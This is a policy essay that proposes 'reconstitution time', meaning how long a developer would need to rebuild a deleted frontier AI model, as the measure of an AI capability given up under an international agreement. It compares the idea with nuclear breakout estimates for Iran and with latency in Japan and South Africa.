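# Reconstitution Time as the Measure of a Relinquished AI Capability

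## What reconstitution time measures

Reconstitution time measures how much a company or a state gives up when it surrenders an artificial intelligence (AI) capability. The simplest case is a leading developer that deletes its best model under an international agreement. A stored model is a large file of numbers, and once the file is deleted, nobody at the company can run the model. But the developer still has almost everything it used to make the model, including the chips, the code, the data, and the people who planned the training and fixed problems along the way. Many of the methods are in public papers. Other firms still sell access to their own models, and some have put theirs online for anyone to download.

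With all this in hand, the developer could build a comparable model again, probably faster than it built the first. Relinquishment, which means giving up a capability one already has rather than promising not to acquire it, therefore cannot bring the capability to zero. An agreement could also remove the chips and forbid the staff to work on large models, and each of these steps would slow a rebuild. But the engineers would still remember how they solved the problems, and nobody can recall a published paper. Internet platforms can take down a published model, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts a significant barrier in front of casual misusers, but nobody can withdraw the copies that people have already downloaded.

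Some ability to rebuild always survives, so asking whether a developer still has the capability is of little use. Reconstitution time, which is how long the developer would need to get the capability back, measures how much it has given up. A developer that would need three weeks has given up very little, while one that would need three years has given up a great deal, and other governments would have most of that time to notice and respond.

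Nuclear policy already uses a similar measure called breakout time, which is the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Negotiators designed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to a standard of one year (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). The parallel with AI is imperfect because a developer that hands over or deletes a model may have kept a copy, whereas a state that ships its enriched uranium abroad no longer has it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how researchers have used the comparison, reports the view that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear counterpart and could undermine controls on hardware.

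### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached at a given date. Its developer first collects data, much of it text and computer code, and filters out what is duplicated or worthless. In the next stage, pretraining, the model works through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicting each from the ones before it. After every batch, the training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve later predictions. No engineer writes the weights by hand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that training sets hundreds of billions to trillions of them.

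A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers and on tasks, such as programming problems, where software or people can score the result. This teaches the model to follow instructions and work through long problems.

A model's weights are expensive to produce but comparatively cheap to use. Anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that training a frontier model takes perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on the regulation of frontier models, therefore treats access to the weights as equivalent to having trained the model oneself, without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars.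 A developer that deletes the weights loses the finished product and has to pay for the training again to get it back.

Rebuilding a model mostly takes training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, which researchers count in FLOP. A common rule of thumb estimates pretraining compute as six times the number of active weights times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion active weights and 10 trillion tokens of data would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues give similar figures of about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of January 2025, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both are open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights and cannot recall them. For a given stock of chips, training compute sets the minimum length of a training run, which is one way a model's size affects the time needed to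 rebuild it.

The training compute needed to reach a given capability falls with algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data. The estimates that Barnett collects range widely, from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction per year, but even the low end matters here. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that stolen weights are worth the training cost they save, and that for a model at the level of GPT-4 this value has fallen about fourfold a year through better algorithms and chips combined. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million on the day of deletion costs about $6 million two years later, so the developer's sacrifice shrinks even if nobody breaks the agreement.

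A developer that has deleted its best model can also rebuild faster through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The developer can collect those outputs from a competitor's model if it can download that model or buy access to it.

### The definition

Reconstitution time is the calendar time from the decision to rebuild a relinquished capability until a system again passes the agreed test for it. It is stated with a probability.

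A new system counts as a full recovery if it restores the relinquished capability, even if it differs from the old system in other ways. For example, if the parties wanted to remove the ability to find and exploit software flaws, a smaller model that can do this counts, even if it is less capable at everything else. The definition must also specify who is rebuilding and from what date, because a company that still has its data centres will rebuild much faster than one that has lost them, and both will need less time as methods improve.

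Reconstitution time should in principle be measured from the decision to rebuild the capability, but outsiders cannot see that decision. Brundage calls this a "last mile" problem in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, a June 2025 essay on whether AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors can verify large-scale uranium enrichment more easily than a decision to build a weapon, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed at the time about whether Iran had made that decision. Brundage expects similar disputes over AI. Some of the reconstitution time will therefore usually have passed before outsiders know about the decision.

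The measure includes a probability partly because training runs fail and schedules slip. Without one, a figure of nine months could mean that the rebuilder has an even chance of finishing by then or that it is almost certain to need longer, and the difference matters greatly to a government planning a response.

Hidden copies are the other reason for it. Barnett points out that ordinary training spreads many copies of the weights over many chips and saves numerous checkpoints (snapshots of the unfinished model). The weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If a copy survives, reconstitution time is the time it takes to load that copy onto working chips, which might be hours or days. An inspector who thinks there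 is a one-in-ten chance of a hidden copy cannot be more than 90 percent confident in any longer figure, however carefully someone has estimated what retraining would take.

### Lags and first arrivals

The lag between two AI developers is the time since the leader had the capabilities the follower has now, measured while both are still advancing. This differs from reconstitution time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes American models to be around seven months ahead of the nearest Chinese ones. That does not mean that an American developer would need seven months to replace a deleted model, or even that a Chinese developer would need seven months to catch up with an American one that had stopped.

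The difference can be large. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause agreed between two rival powers, separates the capability gap between leader and follower, the calendar lag, and the catch-up time, which is how long a leader that halts stays ahead. In Gan's main example the follower is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up. The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research at some speed *a*, and it absorbs knowledge from the leader, which closes a fixed fraction *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month. While both keep moving at the same pace, the lag is *G* / (*a* + *δG*). Once the leader halts, and if *a* stays constant, the catch-up time is

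ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

which is always longer than the lag as long as the follower learns anything from the leader. As the gap narrows there is less left to absorb, and the follower has to cover the last stretch at the slower speed of its own research.

Gan then keeps the six-month lag fixed and changes the follower. If all of the follower's progress comes from its own research, it catches up in 6.0 months. If it also has the leader's compute, it catches up in 4.4. The same lag can therefore lead to catch-up times of 4.4, 6 or 12 months. Gan takes the lag and the twelve-month figure from a published scenario and does not present them as measurements, but the reason for the spread does not depend on the exact values. A developer rebuilding its own deleted model would probably be among the faster cases, since it has a leader's staff and perhaps a leader's chips.

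Reconstitution time also differs from the time needed to reach a capability that nobody has had, which is what proposals for a pause are mostly about. Scher and colleagues, whose proposed agreement would limit the size of training runs, think that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up with today's frontier. They say it is unclear how long anyone would then need to reach superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). Anyone forecasting a first arrival like this has to allow that current methods may never get there, whereas a developer rebuilding a capability knows that it can be built, roughly how much compute it took, and which of its earlier ideas failed. This should make reconstitution time shorter than the original development time and easier to put bounds on.

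### The test

A relinquishment protects the other parties only if they can stop or answer a rebuild before it is complete. In one line:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < reconstitution time

Detection runs from the decision to rebuild until another party has evidence it is willing to rely on. Deciding includes both the argument over that evidence and the choice of a response. Acting lasts until the response takes effect, whether the response is cutting power to a data centre or restarting one's own programme. The response window is the reconstitution time minus the time needed to decide and act, and detection has to fall within it. Suppose a rebuild takes nine months, and governments need two months to agree on a response and one to carry it out. The window is then six months, and inspectors who find the new training run in the seventh month are too late.

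In Gan's formal model of a pause, a leader that has halted keeps its lead if the detection delay plus the response time is shorter than the follower's catch-up time, or if the pause is due to end before the follower would catch up. The model also shows how an agreement can pass this test when the parties sign it and fail later. Both sides keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later has more compute to cheat with. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two, while the visible gap in capability stays the same. A rule that inspectors must detect cheating within 12 months is just adequate at the start. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors detect it ten months later, they have met the rule, but the follower has already overtaken the leader. The same reasoning applies to a deleted model if the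 developer keeps its chips and adds more.

A missed deadline is also harder to remedy for a model than for a reactor or a missile silo. Once the new weights exist, the rebuilder can copy them, which brings back the problem of verifying deletion. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach about AI, Daley (2026) says that a system that detects a prohibited run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". A response therefore has to take effect while training is still under way.

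### How developed the idea is

Few sources explicitly apply breakout time to AI, and the earliest found so far is Brundage's 2025 essay. He thought the time might be hours, minutes or even seconds for some specific but important change, and months or more for the most dangerous activities. He offered no way to narrow this down, writing, "We just don't know yet." A September 2026 proposal would set the limits of an AI pause by the breakout time they leave, but like Brundage's essay, it is mainly about progress towards capabilities that do not yet exist. Daley discusses detecting breakout but doesn't say how long it would take.

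Two other works reason about time more concretely. Finke asked how much notice a state should give before withdrawing from an agreement that caps training compute. He imagined a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build the facilities. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so he recommended four months' notice. Basing a deadline on a physical step that someone has already timed is sensible, but a developer that deletes a model and keeps its data centres would skip this step. Gan's paper is the most developed of the group and comes closest to a method, but it still describes a follower approaching a frozen frontier, and Gan says its inputs are illustrative.

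The surrender of an existing model has had much less attention, perhaps because those who write about strict limits would rather that nobody trained the model in the first place. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that advocates halting the most dangerous AI development, argues this. Since nobody can verify deletion, he thinks that once a dangerous model has been trained, the minimum response is to monitor what its developer runs on its chips, and that even this may come after someone has taken a copy. This is a strong argument for acting early, but it is less useful to governments that reach agreement only after the model exists. As of October 2026, those governments appear to have no agreed method of estimating reconstitution time and no published estimate for any particular model.

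## How breakout time was calculated for Iran

Governments and independent analysts used the same method to estimate Iran's breakout time, although they disagreed about the inputs. The method works because enriching uranium is a physical process with a known workload. An analyst calculates how much enrichment one bomb requires, subtracts what the country has already done, and divides the rest by the rate at which its centrifuges can enrich uranium.

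### The work in one bomb

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope a weapon needs, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. A standard weapon uses uranium that is about 90 percent uranium-235. To raise the share, engineers turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in centrifuges, which separate the lighter molecules from the slightly heavier ones. A single centrifuge separates very little, so Iran connects them in cascades of roughly 170. Each cascade produces enriched uranium and a waste stream called tails, which still contains a little uranium-235.

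The usual target is one "significant quantity", which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines as 25 kg of uranium-235, or 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. In *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, Albright and Burkhard (2020) of the Institute for Science and International Security use a slightly lower target of 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium in total. They note that a real first weapon might need more or less, depending on its design and how much material is lost in making it.

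Analysts measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a cascade turns a mass of feed *F* into a mass of product *P* and a mass of tails *T*, and the fractions of uranium-235 in them are *x*f, *x*p and *x*t. Neither uranium nor uranium-235 can disappear, so

*F* = *P* + *T*

*F* *x*f = *P* *x*p + *T* *x*t

The separative work is then

SWU = *P* V(*x*p) + *T* V(*x*t) − *F* V(*x*f), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

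The function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes richer in either one. Separative work is the total gain in V from the cascade's input to its output.

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes in the early stages. The Washington Institute, using a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin, calculates that producing one kilogram of 90 percent uranium with tails of 0.4 percent takes about 170 SWU from natural uranium, 63 from uranium at 3.67 percent, and 18 from uranium at just under 20 percent. The early stages take more work because they remove most of the uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, while uranium at 20 percent has four. A country with a stock of 20 percent uranium has therefore done nearly nine-tenths of the work, so the starting stockpile matters as much as the number of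 centrifuges.

Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, does about 1 SWU a year. In its simplest form the calculation is

breakout time = SWU still needed / (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year) + set-up time

*Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (Heinonen, 2015) applied this method to Iran shortly before the nuclear deal. Heinonen, who once ran the IAEA's inspections, estimated that enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU). Iran's 9,000 working IR-1 centrifuges, each producing about one SWU a year, would need 5,000/9,000 of a year, or between six and seven months.

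### A worked example

The 2015 deal allowed Iran 5,060 operating IR-1 centrifuges for ten years and 300 kg of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 percent for fifteen years. *Coming Up Short*, an online essay on Iranian breakout scenarios, uses these limits in a simple two-stage calculation, in which Iran first makes enough 3.67 percent uranium and then enriches it to 90 percent.

For the second stage, the essay assumes tails of 1.5 percent, which wastes uranium but reduces the separative work. From the two conservation equations, each kilogram of product needs (0.90 − 0.015) / (0.0367 − 0.015), or about 40 kg of feed, and the separative work is about 40 SWU. A bomb's worth, taken as 25 kg, therefore needs about 1,000 kg of 3.67 percent uranium and 1,000 SWU. In the first stage, each kilogram of 3.67 percent uranium takes about 4.7 SWU to produce if the tails are 0.3 percent.

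Iran starts with 300 kg and has to make 700 kg more, which takes about 3,300 SWU. Its centrifuges start with a combined capacity of about 5,000 SWU a year. The essay assumes that Iran reinstalls two cascades of 170 IR-1s every month and that each batch starts work the following month.

| Month | Capacity (SWU per year) | 3.67% uranium made (kg) | Stock at end of month (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 89 | 389 |
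| 2 | 5,340 | 95 | 483 |
| 3 | 5,680 | 101 | 584 |
| 4 | 6,020 | 107 | 691 |
| 5 | 6,360 | 113 | 804 |
| 6 | 6,700 | 119 | 922 |
| 7 | 7,040 | 125 | 1,047 |

The stock passes 1,000 kg in the seventh month. The second stage then takes just under two months, for a total of about nine. Engineers would also have to reconnect the cascades for higher enrichment. Adding time for this, which the essay does "with some hand-waving", brings the total close to a year. Albright and Burkhard's more detailed calculator, which they adjusted to fit computer simulations of Iranian cascades, gives 12.4 months. The simple version starts with too much uranium. The deal counted the 300 kg as hexafluoride, which contains only about 203 kg of uranium, and starting from 203 kg adds about three weeks.

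Before the deal took effect, Iran had over 18,000 IR-1 centrifuges and 14 tons of uranium enriched to about 3.5 percent. Roughly 1.25 tons of that uranium is enough for a bomb, so Iran could skip the first stage of enrichment. In theory, 18,000 centrifuges could do the remaining 1,000 SWU in three weeks, but Albright and Burkhard warn that textbook formulas underestimate breakout time for a programme like Iran's. Their calculator gives 2.2 months, in line with the two to three months most people quoted at the time.

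Extending breakout time to a year required both limits. If Iran had cut its machines to 5,000 but kept its stockpile, it would have needed about two and a half months to do the remaining 1,000 SWU of enrichment. If it had given up the stockpile but kept 18,000 machines, breakout would have taken about three months by Heinonen's figures.

### The stored machines

Under the deal, Iran stored the centrifuges it took out of service rather than destroying them, including about 1,000 of a later model, the IR-2m. The US Department of Energy assumed that if Iran raced for a bomb, it would reinstall its IR-1s but leave the IR-2ms in storage. On that assumption, Albright and Burkhard get the 12.4 months above, close to the official figure of twelve. When they include the IR-2ms, breakout time falls to seven or eight months.

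The drop is easy to check. An IR-2m does about 3.6 SWU a year, so 1,000 of them add 3,600 SWU a year, or about 70 percent of the capacity the deal left running. Albright and Burkhard assume that Iran could reinstall them over three months. With that assumption, the simple calculation has Iran reaching the 1,000 kg in about the fifth month instead of the seventh, and the total falls from nearly nine months to just over six. This does not include time to reconnect the cascades.

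The two sides disagreed about what Iran would do, not about physics, since one calculator reproduces both results. The Institute had the better argument. The IR-2m was among Iran's best machines and broke down less often than the IR-1, so a government in a hurry had good reason to use it. Iran did bring back a cascade of IR-2ms in 2019, early in its breaches of the deal, although it was not racing for a bomb at the time. According to Albright and Burkhard, senior US and French officials privately confirmed to one of them the assumption that Iran would use IR-2ms, but supporters of the deal did not acknowledge it in public.

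The same issue returned when the parties tried to revive the deal in 2022. By then Iran was running about 1,850 advanced centrifuges, and JINSA (2022), an advocacy group, estimated that breakout time would be 6.5 months if Iran merely stored them. US officials also expected a breakout time of less than twelve months under a restored deal, according to Iran International's *US Officials*.

### What Iran did after 2018

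The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in stages in July 2019, when its enriched uranium stock passed 300 kg and it started enriching to 4.5 percent. By February 2020 Albright and Burkhard put breakout time at 3.8 months. In 2021 Iran began enriching to 60 percent, and Albright and Burkhard estimated a breakout time of about one month in *Iran's Recent, Irreversible Nuclear Advances*. By August 2024 the time to produce enough uranium for a first bomb was so short that analysts were counting how many bombs' worth Iran could make. Albright, Faragasso and Stricker (2024), in *Analysis of August 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report*, calculated that Iran could produce enough weapon-grade uranium for nine weapons in a month.

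Exporting or diluting its enriched uranium would not have removed Iran's knowledge of how to build and run better centrifuges. In 2025 Iran was installing around six cascades a month instead of two, with machines that each did about 6 SWU a year instead of 1. *Coming Up Short* estimates that breakout would take four to five months if Iran went back to the 2015 limits with those abilities, and still only six or seven months if it gave up every centrifuge and all its enriched uranium.

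This result assumes that Iran has new centrifuges in storage or can make them as fast as it installs them. If it can't, breakout would take longer. Nobody outside Iran knows, because IAEA monitoring of centrifuge production largely ended in 2021 and later attacks damaged the factories. Even so, the estimate shows how Iran could give up more than it did in 2015 and still end up closer to a bomb.

### What the figure leaves out

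Breakout time ends when a country has enough enriched gas for one bomb. Its engineers would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, assemble the explosives around it and, for most military purposes, fit the bomb to a missile. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) gives a range of estimates for how long this takes. Former US officials said about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 estimated six months for the uranium and about two years for the bomb. *Steps to Weaponization* (2025), from FDD, an advocacy group critical of Iran, estimated only days for the uranium and perhaps six months for a crude device.

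The Arms Control Association objects that people often mistake breakout time for the time needed to build a weapon, which makes the danger seem more immediate than it is and can help to justify a military strike. Albright and Burkhard count only the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, because Iran could do the remaining work in small secret workshops and other governments might learn nothing more until it tested a bomb. On this view, breakout time measures how long others have to act while the work is still large enough to detect. Both points are sound, but the second justifies the measure only for people who remember that it leaves out the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon.

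Breakout time also covers only the first bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* argues that Iran is very unlikely to break out for a single weapon, and that making several would take longer and increase the chances of detection.

Secret sites are a more serious omission. The one-year figure covered only Iran's declared plants, but US intelligence agencies thought Iran would more probably use undeclared ones if it decided to build a bomb. Albright and Burkhard estimated that a hidden plant with 3,000 IR-2ms, fed with low-enriched uranium from elsewhere, would need 3.1 months. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) explains that the calculation also left out plutonium, the other bomb material, because Iran had not finished the reactor that might have produced it.

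Other critics pointed out that the one-year breakout time would not last. Heinonen thought newer centrifuges might be ten to twenty times as efficient as the IR-1, although Iran would need at least three years to run them on any scale. The deal allowed Iran to install more advanced machines from the deal's eleventh year. *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016), which the Institute for Science and International Security wrote after seeing Iran's unpublished plan for these machines, put breakout time in the thirteenth year at four months.

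Iran's permitted centrifuges kept producing low-enriched uranium, so Iran had to keep exporting or converting the surplus to stay below the 300 kg stockpile limit. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), written before the agreement was finalized, argued that Iran could begin a breakout simply by stopping and blaming transport problems or a fault in the conversion plant.

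Breakout time measures ability, which can grow while a government's intentions stay the same. Between 2019 and mid-2020, Iran's breakout time fell from about a year to between three and six months, but in June 2020 the US State Department still judged that Iran was not working on a weapon. The Arms Control Association saw Iran's breaches as open, reversible steps to press for relief from sanctions. Other states have been able to build a bomb for decades and have not done so.

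### The case for using it anyway

Richard Nephew, a former US official who worked on Iran, defended the use of breakout time in Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off*. He accepted that reasonable people could doubt whether a dash for a bomb was the right risk to plan around, and that breakout time was not the only test of a deal. But the negotiators had adopted it as a "measure of merit", and under the deal it would rise from two or three months to at least a year. He said the deal also put the plutonium route many years away.

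Supporters also argued that the deal could work with a breakout time of less than a year. Heinonen said an agreement needs a breakout time long enough to detect a violation and then reverse it. A year was meant to cover both with some margin. In 2022 the former US official Robert Einhorn said that six months would be enough to respond to an open breakout, by force if necessary. If he was right, the stored IR-2ms made the official figure misleading without making the deal useless.

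The defence is strongest when someone uses breakout time to compare two situations. Turning gas into a working bomb takes about as long with the deal as without it, so leaving that step out hardly affects the difference between three months and twelve. But a figure of twelve months is a poor guide to how long the world would have to respond, because that depends on what Iran has hidden and when anyone finds out.

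### Estimating recovery after the 2025 strikes

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and its nuclear complex at Isfahan. Analysts had been estimating how quickly working centrifuges could enrich uranium, but after the attacks they had to estimate how quickly Iran could rebuild the centrifuges. The time needed to rebuild is closer to what reconstitution time means for AI.

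*Disruption or Dismantlement*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates Iran's breakout time in two cases and calls any such estimate highly speculative. In one case, Iran still has its whole stockpile, including about 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. It could install nine cascades of stored centrifuges in about six weeks and then enrich enough uranium for one weapon in 5 to 10 days. Allowing for delays, CSIS puts breakout time at one to three months.

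If the strikes had destroyed or buried the 20 and 60 percent uranium, Iran would have to start again from uranium below 5 percent and would need 15 to 20 cascades. CSIS estimated six months to a year to rebuild the capacity, 10 to 12 weeks to install the cascades, and one to two months to enrich, for a total of at least 6 to 12 months. The shortest times for the three steps add up to more than nine months, so a total of six months is possible only if the steps overlap.

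Official accounts of the damage varied much more widely. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme, while the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in a leaked, low-confidence assessment that they had set it back by months. Israeli officials thought the enriched uranium was buried at the sites. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, thought centrifuges there were very unlikely to have survived, but he understood from a message from Iran's foreign minister that Iran had moved nuclear material before the attack.

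The estimates differed partly because they relied on different evidence. CSIS suggests that Israel relied more on agents in Iran, and the United States and the IAEA more on satellite images and seismic data. Israeli analysts also seem to have expected Iran to move to new sites, and American analysts to have expected it to repair the old ones.

Nephew thinks the largest difference between analysts may be how they define a rebuilt programme. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Reconstitution Options*, he describes four possible meanings: Iran might rely on foreign reactors and fuel, restore everything under inspection, restore everything in secret, or build a much smaller programme solely for weapons. He adds that Iran could probably make a few crude bombs without rebuilding much, using the uranium and chemical equipment it was likely to have left. Honest estimates can therefore range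 from months for a crude bomb to years for the full programme.

The latest public US estimate dates from May 2026, after a second US-Israeli campaign against Iran began in February. Sources told Reuters, in a report carried by The Express Tribune (2026), that before June 2025 Iran could have made the uranium and built a bomb in three to six months. The 2025 strikes lengthened this to between nine months and a year. Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026) reports that the figure had not changed since, partly because the new campaign had largely avoided nuclear targets. Unlike the twelve months of the 2015 deal, these estimates include the time needed to build the weapon, so the similar figures do not show that Iran is back where it was.

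The inputs have become harder to check. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began, and in November 2026 The Times of Israel's *Iran producing up to 50 ballistic missiles a month* still called the surviving amount unclear. Inspectors have not visited the three bombed sites since June 2025. According to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*, the agency does not know exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* reports that satellite images showed no sign of renewed enrichment by August. But CSIS's two cases differ mainly in whether the stockpile survived, which outsiders still cannot determine.

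### What carries over to AI

The basic calculation applies well to AI, with training compute replacing separative work and chips replacing centrifuges. Chips are also numerous, expensive and hard to make, so inspectors have something to count.

An AI estimate also needs to state what the developer starts with. A developer that deletes its best model but keeps a slightly weaker one is like Iran with a stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent, since much of the work is already done. The starting stock should also include chips that the developer has promised not to use for training. The IR-2m dispute was about centrifuges that Iran would have had to take out of storage and reinstall. A company may only need to reassign chips that are already running in its data centres, so an estimate that leaves them out would be harder to defend than the Energy Department's was.

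The calculation for Iran used a fixed workload, but a calculation for AI cannot, because algorithmic progress reduces the compute that a model needs. A kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes the same separative work every year for a given feed and tails, and a better centrifuge only does that work faster. The endpoint for AI is also less definite than 25 kg of uranium-235, which can be weighed. And Iran would have faced months of further work after enrichment, while a developer can use a model almost as soon as training ends.

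Iran's breakout time under the 2015 limits fell by more than half in ten years, largely because its engineers had learned to make better centrifuges and install them faster. A count of centrifuges and uranium on the day of an agreement would not have shown this learning, just as a count of chips would not show similar learning among an AI developer's staff.

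## Latent nuclear states and rebuilding after disarmament

South Africa is the closest nuclear precedent for deleting an AI model because it built bombs and then dismantled them, whereas Iran had no bomb to give up. Japan and other states that could build nuclear weapons but have chosen not to are also useful for studying how analysts judge an ability that its owner is not using.

### Measuring latency

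Scholars describe such states as latent. Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) defines latency as the technical capacity to build the bomb, which leaves open how quickly a state could do it. Fuhrmann and Tkach's *Almost nuclear* (2015) measures latency by whether a country has a plant that enriches uranium or reprocesses spent reactor fuel to separate out the plutonium. By their count, 31 countries had this capacity at some point between 1939 and 2012, and only ten countries have ever built a bomb. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 plants, with the process each one used, whether it had a military purpose, whether its owner may have built it in secret, and whether another country helped.

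A list of plants shows which states could build a weapon but gives little indication of how long they would need. A country counts as latent whether it has one small laboratory for separating plutonium or an industrial plant. The list also doesn't show why a government wanted a plant. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, reports that some countries are considering enriching their own uranium because Russia dominates the supply, and points out that latency need not lead to a bomb.

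Volpe asks whether latency gives a state any leverage. Some governments have won concessions from superpowers by threatening to build a bomb, but a greater capacity to build one does not bring greater leverage. The state has to make its threat believable and also persuade others that it will stop if it gets what it wants. Volpe finds that these two requirements conflict, because a state very close to a bomb has trouble convincing anyone that it won't build one.

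### Japan

Japan has far more bomb material than Iran ever had. It owned 44.4 tons of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, with 9.9 tons in Japan and the rest abroad, according to Japanese government figures cited by a Chinese arms control official in 1news.az's *Beijing sounds the alarm over Tokyo's nuclear potential*. The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium as enough for one bomb, so the domestic stock alone could make more than 1,200. Japan expects the long-delayed reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to produce its first 0.6 tons in the second half of fiscal 2027 and 3.2 tons a year from fiscal 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026).

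Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a bomb range from six months to five years. In Arms Control Wonk's *How Long For Japan To Build A Deterrent?* (2006), the proliferation specialist Jeffrey Lewis tried to trace the six-month figure. The oldest mention he found was in a 1986 newspaper article, which quoted an unnamed "local expert". Later writers gave the figure as 183 days and attributed it to a Japanese official, a politician or a magazine, but none of them produced the original article. One academic cited a 1994 newspaper story about a secret British report, but the story did not include the six-month figure.

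The longer estimates come from people who had studied the work involved. In 1967, US intelligence estimated that Japan would need three to five years and $500 million to $600 million to develop a warhead for a ballistic missile. In 2006, experts at several Japanese government organisations estimated that a prototype would take at least three to five years, several hundred engineers, and about $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion, according to Truthdig's *Japan Considers Building Nukes*.

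Much of the gap comes from two assumptions in the 2006 study. Japan's plutonium comes mainly from power reactors and is less suitable for weapons than plutonium made for the purpose. The study assumed that Japan would not use it and would make better material in a different kind of reactor. It also assumed that Japan would want a warhead that worked with a missile, whereas the six-month figure usually refers to any nuclear device. Lewis thinks officials give longer estimates because they would have to spend the billions and would want to do the job properly. By the definition used for Iran, Japan's breakout time is close to zero if power-reactor plutonium counts and could be years if it does not.

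Both kinds of estimate still circulate. Defense Priorities' *Trump shock spurs Japan to think about the unthinkable* (2025) reports a senior Japanese lawmaker's claim that Japan could build a weapon in as little as six months. In the same article, the think tank's own analyst, Jennifer Kavanagh, estimates that a device small enough for a missile would take a couple of years. The lawmaker may be right about a crude device, but a real calculation would probably not have given the same answer in 1986 and 2025, after four decades of change in Japan's nuclear industry. A reconstitution time for an AI model could become a slogan in the same way if people repeat the number of months without saying what the rebuilt model would have to do.

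### South Africa

South Africa had built six bombs by 1989 and begun a seventh. They were gun-type weapons, the simplest design, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme soon after taking office. Engineers took the bombs apart in 1990 and 1991, and in July 1991 South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. De Klerk first told the public about the bombs in March 1993.

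The engineers destroyed the casings and other components, and officials shredded most of the design documents. The government closed the plant that had enriched the uranium and later filled in the shafts drilled for a nuclear test. But South Africa kept the uranium, melting it down and storing it under IAEA inspection for use in a research reactor and in producing medical isotopes. Outside estimates from around 2015 still put the stock at about 220 kg, enough for four more bombs at the roughly 55 kg each had used.

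South Africa dismantled its bombs but kept the enriched uranium, so it gave up the parts it could have replaced most quickly. Enriching the uranium had taken years. The remaining work was to cast and machine it and assemble a weapon, which the same engineers had already done six times. If a government had changed its mind in the early 1990s, a first new bomb would probably have taken months rather than years, although the time would have grown as the engineers retired and their skills faded. Inspections were the main protection against a rebuild. The IAEA aims to check uranium of this kind about once a month, so other governments should have had early warning if South Africa had removed it.

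Shredding the documents made a rebuild harder, but inspectors also needed records. To be confident that no bomb remained, the IAEA had to confirm that South Africa had declared all the uranium it had ever enriched, and it relied on the enrichment plant's old operating records to do so. AI developers would face a similar choice over their training logs. Destroying the logs would remove a guide to rebuilding the model, but also a way for inspectors to check which models the developer had trained.

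### Rebuilding after abolition

South Africa disarmed alone, and no rival was waiting to see whether it would rebuild. The debate about abolishing all nuclear weapons concerns a harder case, in which several rivals disarm at once and all know how to rebuild.

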